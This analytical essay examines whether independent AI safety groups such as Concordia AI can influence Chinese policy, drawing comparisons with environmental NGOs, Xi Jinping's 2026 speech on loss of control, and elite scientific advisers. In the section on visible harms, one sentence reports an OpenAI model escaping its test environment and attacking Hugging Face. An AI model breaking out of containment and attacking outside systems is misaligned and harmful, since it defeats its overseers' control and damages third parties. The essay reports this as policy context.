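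Rivalry with the United States makes officials more protective of the people who build AI. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) describes reports that provincial authorities screened investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders. Some employees reportedly gave up their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets. Officials also told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Engineers at a paper mill would probably not be treated this way. A safety group depends on conversations with AI researchers, and these restrictions make those conversations riskier for both sides.

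AI is a government priority, but so were dams and steel, and the central government still suspended the Nu dams and ordered cuts in steel capacity. A strategic industry can also attract more regulation. Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing loosens its control of technology when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. It cracked down on technology companies from 2020 to 2022, relaxed after ChatGPT showed that American models were ahead, and showed signs of tightening again after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. These few years are limited evidence of a cycle, and Singer and Sheehan add that a weak economy now gives officials a reason not to tighten control.

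In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China says she expects tighter rules, including more testing of models before release. That would create work for evaluators, though state institutes would probably get most of it. AI's strategic importance is therefore a serious obstacle for a group that wants slower development or close foreign contacts, but a much smaller one for a group that tests models.

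### Harms that nobody can photograph

Beijing's residents could see the smog, but the most severe AI harms have not happened. Officials can therefore give these harms a low priority, as a state-affiliated think tank did with loss of control of AI.

A minor traffic accident in Wuhan shows how much a visible event can matter. In 2024 the search company Baidu was expanding its driverless taxi service there. A local taxi company published a letter accusing technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, and about two weeks later a Baidu taxi hit a pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt. The dispute became a leading topic on Chinese social media. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan writes that several influential people in Chinese AI policy independently told him the episode had changed official thinking about job losses. He also heard that drivers had organised a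 kind of strike by repeatedly ordering and cancelling the taxis, but he found no record of it.

In early 2024, before the accident, Sheehan asked about a dozen Chinese policy specialists to rank seven AI risks, and they placed job losses sixth. When he repeated the survey in early 2026, job losses came second, almost level with misinformation. He calls these surveys "very unscientific", and China's poor job market could explain much of the change. Still, the dispute about taxis seems to have raised concern about job losses more than years of papers on employment did.

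Environmental groups sometimes won before the damage occurred, as with the Nu dams and the green peafowl. But an official who wants to wait can defend that decision more easily with AI, because nobody can calculate from a model's size when it might escape human control, whereas an engineer can work out from a dam's height which land it will flood.

Some AI risks have become more visible, though. OpenClaw, an AI agent that became a craze in China in early 2026, prompted warnings from several agencies, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. On the podcast ChinaTalk that May, Sheehan said the biggest recent change in China's safety discussion was Mythos, an Anthropic model whose abilities had raised fears of cheap cyberattacks. Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, mentions an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI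 models. Evaluators who warn about cyberattacks or runaway agents can now cite real events, while those who warn about engineered pathogens still have only test results.

### Evidence inside a few companies

Environmental groups struggled to get data that factories had, but AI companies may not even have evidence about the risks of their systems. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese developers test for frontier risks far less than American ones do, partly because they already spend so much effort complying with government rules. Graylin found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation. In 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the industry's safety commitments had fulfilled them.

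Outsiders have no right to the evidence that does exist. Triolo says a thorough evaluation may require versions of the model saved during training and records of its internal activity. He found little public evidence that even Shanghai AI Lab could legally demand access to a competitor's unreleased model. Concordia AI, which lacks the standing of a state laboratory, can get inside access only when a company invites it, as DeepSeek did.

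Outsiders can still test China's many open-weight models, but only as long as companies and the government allow their release. When Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) launched GLM-5.3, it held back the weights for safety reasons. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving that justification, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The delay may have been wise, but it made outsiders wait to test the weights.

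Reports emerged in July 2026 that Beijing might restrict exports of China's most advanced AI models. Concordia AI concluded in October that the new controls were "not the end of open weight". If later rules are stricter, independent evaluators will lose much of their access to the models, leaving them worse off than environmental groups that could at least photograph a factory from outside.

### Starting after the tightening

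Friends of Nature had more than twenty years to build a reputation before the arrests of 2015. Concordia AI began around 2020, when the Overseas NGO Law and compulsory party branches were already in place. A second or third independent group starting today would face the same rules without Concordia's contacts.

Concordia AI has benefited slightly from starting after the looser conditions of the 2000s, because it did not build its work around methods that the police later stopped tolerating. Yirenping did, and could not adapt in time. But the late start has also left the field with so few organisations that closing one would remove most of its independent policy work. When the authorities closed an environmental group in the 2000s, hundreds of others carried on.

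### Xi Jinping at the World AI Conference

The best evidence that AI safety will get more room comes from China's top leader. Xi Jinping attended the annual World AI Conference in person for the first time when its ninth meeting opened in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 (Vaid, 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and promised to refine measures to "forestall loss of control" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026).

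Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, says this is Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically in AI. In January he had raised it with the party's Politburo when talking about future technologies in general. She is not sure that he meant what foreign safety researchers mean by the term. An essay published in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech suggested a broader idea of human control, which includes preserving people's judgement and power. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes that leaders used to leave safety until the end of their speeches. She thinks they have more reason to discuss it now that Chinese models are close to the best in the world.

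Two people who attended the conference drew different conclusions from it. Triolo thought Xi's remarks were groundbreaking, and reports that a leading safety researcher joked that they "could have been written by me". He saw a maturing network in which Shanghai AI Lab builds the tests while institutes in Beijing work out which dangers matter. Graylin, whose contacts included people close to the regulators, concluded that the authorities still care mainly about politically sensitive content. He expects proposals about loss of control to fail, and thinks cooperation against criminals who use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks has a better chance.

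Triolo and Graylin may both be right about the people they met. Triolo spent much of his time with safety researchers, whose field has grown, while Graylin asked about the priorities of labs and regulators, which change more slowly. In September the internet regulator warned about loss of control, so Graylin's prediction already looks too pessimistic about official language, though it may still be right about what inspectors check.

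Beijing's diplomatic ambitions also help. The day before the conference, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and has no major Western democracy as a member. China needs people who can discuss AI risk credibly with foreigners, and Concordia AI is good at this. Its forum at the conference featured Yoshua Bengio alongside Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Lab, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua.

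But people who explain China's good intentions do well in diplomacy, and a group that publishes embarrassing test results may be less welcome there. Xi also did not mention NGOs in the speech. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) does include "civil organizations" among those who should coordinate on AI safety. A group can quote it when asking to take part, though the phrase does not give any group the right to do so.

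### Control or consent?

In a survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 69 per cent of Chinese respondents said the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. Wang argued on the American website Lawfare in June 2026 against taking China's apparent enthusiasm at face value. In her view, control rather than public consent keeps the AI debate there quiet.

Wang argues that censors remove criticism that conflicts with state goals, so people seldom see it. Some people still worry about fraud, chatbots and their jobs, but she says Xi's government has broken up the independent groups, unions and legal networks that could have turned those worries into public pressure. AI makes organising harder still, because facial recognition and automated censorship help the police find people who try. Company founders have also learned to keep quiet from what happened to Jack Ma,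 the Alibaba founder who largely vanished from public view after criticising financial regulators. Wang accepts that the state sometimes responds to public concern, for example by restricting chatbots that make users emotionally dependent, but says the state decides when and how to do so. She warns American negotiators against mistaking Beijing's priorities for the views of Chinese people.

The survey can't show how much of the enthusiasm is genuine. Sheehan offers an explanation that does not depend on censorship. Income per person in China multiplied about 25 times between 1980 and 2020, so people who lived through those decades have good reason to expect new technology to make them richer. The Wuhan dispute also shows that anger about AI can spread online despite censorship. Many Chinese people are probably sincerely optimistic about AI and would also have trouble organising if they changed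 their minds.

Wang's claims about organisations are better supported than her claims about opinions. China has no equivalent of the American parents' groups, unions and digital rights lawyers who campaign about AI, and the treatment of the milk parents and of Yirenping suggests why. But she understates what technical critics can do. Concordia AI can publish poor safety scores for named Chinese companies, although it cannot organise protests or threaten to sue.

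The party-state has its own case for directing the debate. Officials can say that they act faster than a divided democracy, and the ban on AI partners for minors is a fair example. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that many Chinese experts think their country already has a fairly comprehensive system for governing AI, while the United States lacks even a basic federal framework. In a commentary on the internet regulator's website, cited by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Lab wrote that official safety policy now aims to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. State media also present public fear itself as a risk. An article in *Science and Technology Daily*, translated by Sheehan, said that "technological anxiety" must be controllable, just as AI must.

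Speed is an advantage once officials know about a danger and want to deal with it. But the same officials decide which dangers the public hears about, which weakens the case. Officials in Henan hid an HIV epidemic for years and jailed people who exposed it. If a Chinese ministry underestimated an AI risk because the industry was important to it, few people outside the state could say so publicly.

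### Advice that changed the rules

Insiders have sometimes changed AI policy without any public pressure. In April 2023 the internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI that required developers to ensure that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which no company could have done. Singer and Sheehan describe how scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version, published in July, included many of the scholars' suggestions. The rules on AI companions changed in a similar way in 2026. According to AI Safety in China, the final text dropped requirements that companies would have struggled to meet but strengthened protections for children.

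The 2023 case is good evidence that regulators listen to experts, but those experts were asking for looser rules, which some of the country's largest companies also wanted. Safety groups usually ask for stricter ones. The child protection rules are more encouraging in this respect, though officials needed little persuading to protect children.

Insiders have also gained positions from which they could tighten the rules. In 2026 the standards committee TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, which Concordia AI took as a sign that national standards might come sooner. Zhou Bowen, who leads the group, also runs Shanghai AI Lab, helps represent CnAISDA and spoke at Concordia AI's forum. The field is so small that AI safety groups can reach much of the system through a few good relationships, which was never possible in environmental policy, with its thousands of local officials. Relying on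 so few people also means that these groups could lose years of work if one of them retires.

TC260's safety framework is not binding, but the Carnegie Endowment considers it a preview of coming standards and possibly regulations. Geopolitechs is more sceptical, and finds in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* that much of the academic debate has had little influence on policy. People involved in the 2025 version told Sheehan that frontier risks were on the agenda but that they had not decided what to think about them. An adviser with a workable test could have a lot of influence at that stage. Wang's point still applies, because the adviser could not make officials act if they lost interest.

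### Survivors, old fieldwork and claimed victories

The comparison also rests on weak evidence about the NGOs. Researchers mostly interview groups that still exist, which can make a bad strategy look good. For example, if 40 of 50 surviving groups had always cooperated with officials, cooperation would appear to protect groups. But if 800 groups had started out cooperative and 100 confrontational, then 5 per cent of the cooperative groups survived, compared with 10 per cent of the confrontational ones. Nobody has the starting numbers for China, so the claim that cooperative framing keeps groups alive is plausible but unproven.

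Much of the best-known research is also old. Ho's article on embedded activism appeared in 2007, Mertha's on dams in 2009 and Spires's on unregistered groups in 2011. They describe China when its newspapers were livelier and its police paid less attention to foreign money. Their explanations of why officials help NGOs may still be sound, but a new group would probably get less help today than they found.

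It is also hard to know who deserves credit for a policy. Several causes besides NGO advocacy could explain the 2012 air-quality standard and the 2016 decision to drop the Nu dams. The same problem arises with AI. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that official views on AI safety had changed largely because the technology had, and partly because people inside the system had raised the issue. If he is right, some of what looks like successful advocacy would have happened anyway.

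The evidence for insiders' influence comes from fewer people than the number of publications suggests. Scott Singer co-wrote both Carnegie papers on AI policy. Sheehan co-wrote one of them and gave the ChinaTalk interview, and the AI Frontiers essay draws on the other. The researchers' contacts in China probably overlap, and people who advise governments tend to believe their advice mattered. These are careful researchers who often state their doubts, but their agreement shouldn't count as several independent findings.

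Public statements by Chinese experts provide a partial check. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines three leading scientists and finds that most of the warnings it cites were in Chinese and for Chinese audiences, so they were probably not meant to mislead foreigners. This evidence can't show whether the warnings changed any official's decisions.

### Scientists who advise the state

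Elite scientists may be a better precedent than NGOs, because some have influenced policy without a supervisory unit, newspaper campaign or foreign grant. In March 1986 four senior scientists, veterans of China's weapons and space programmes, wrote directly to Deng Xiaoping that the country risked falling behind in high technology. He approved their proposal within two days, and it became the 863 Program, which paid for research in fields including automation and computing.

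China's leading AI safety advocates work in much the same way. Singer and colleagues describe academics as main channels for policy ideas in China, and note that party officials generally run the universities. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, one of the scientists in Logogram's study, served on an expert group of the 863 Program long before he began warning about unreliable AI. High status also lets scientists speak more bluntly than an NGO would dare. Andrew Yao said at the 2024 World AI Conference that if people did nothing about much more powerful AI, "we are going to be eliminated".

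However, the scientists of 1986 were asking for more technology, and scientists who asked for less have had a harder time. In 1957 Huang Wanli, a hydraulic engineer at Tsinghua, warned that silt would ruin the planned Sanmenxia dam on the Yellow River. The authorities labelled him a rightist that year, partly for other criticism, and built the dam anyway. Silt began to fill the reservoir within two years of its completion in 1960. Few scientists today would expect such treatment for a technical objection, but Lao Dongyan's case shows that a post at Tsinghua still gives only limited protection.

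Scientists can also persuade leaders of something harmful. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues that Song Jian, a missile scientist, helped win support for the one-child policy around 1980 with computer projections of population growth. Few people outside the government could check his assumptions or object in public. AI advisers who overstated or understated a danger would face more scrutiny from foreign colleagues than Song did, but not much more from independent groups at home.

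Their institutions give them interests to protect. Zhou's laboratory develops large models, and Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and later said that the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield. Logogram finds that his academy has nonetheless produced little safety research.

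The scientific precedent fits AI safety work that requires expert judgement about future dangers, such as setting thresholds, drafting standards and talking to foreign scientists. It also explains why universities and state laboratories dominate the field. The NGO precedent fits better when an organisation has to find its own money, register, or publish a comparison that embarrasses a powerful company. Concordia AI does both kinds of work. It sits on committees with the scientists but has none of their job security. If an official objects to one of its rankings, its position will be much closer to Green Taihang's than to Andrew Yao's.
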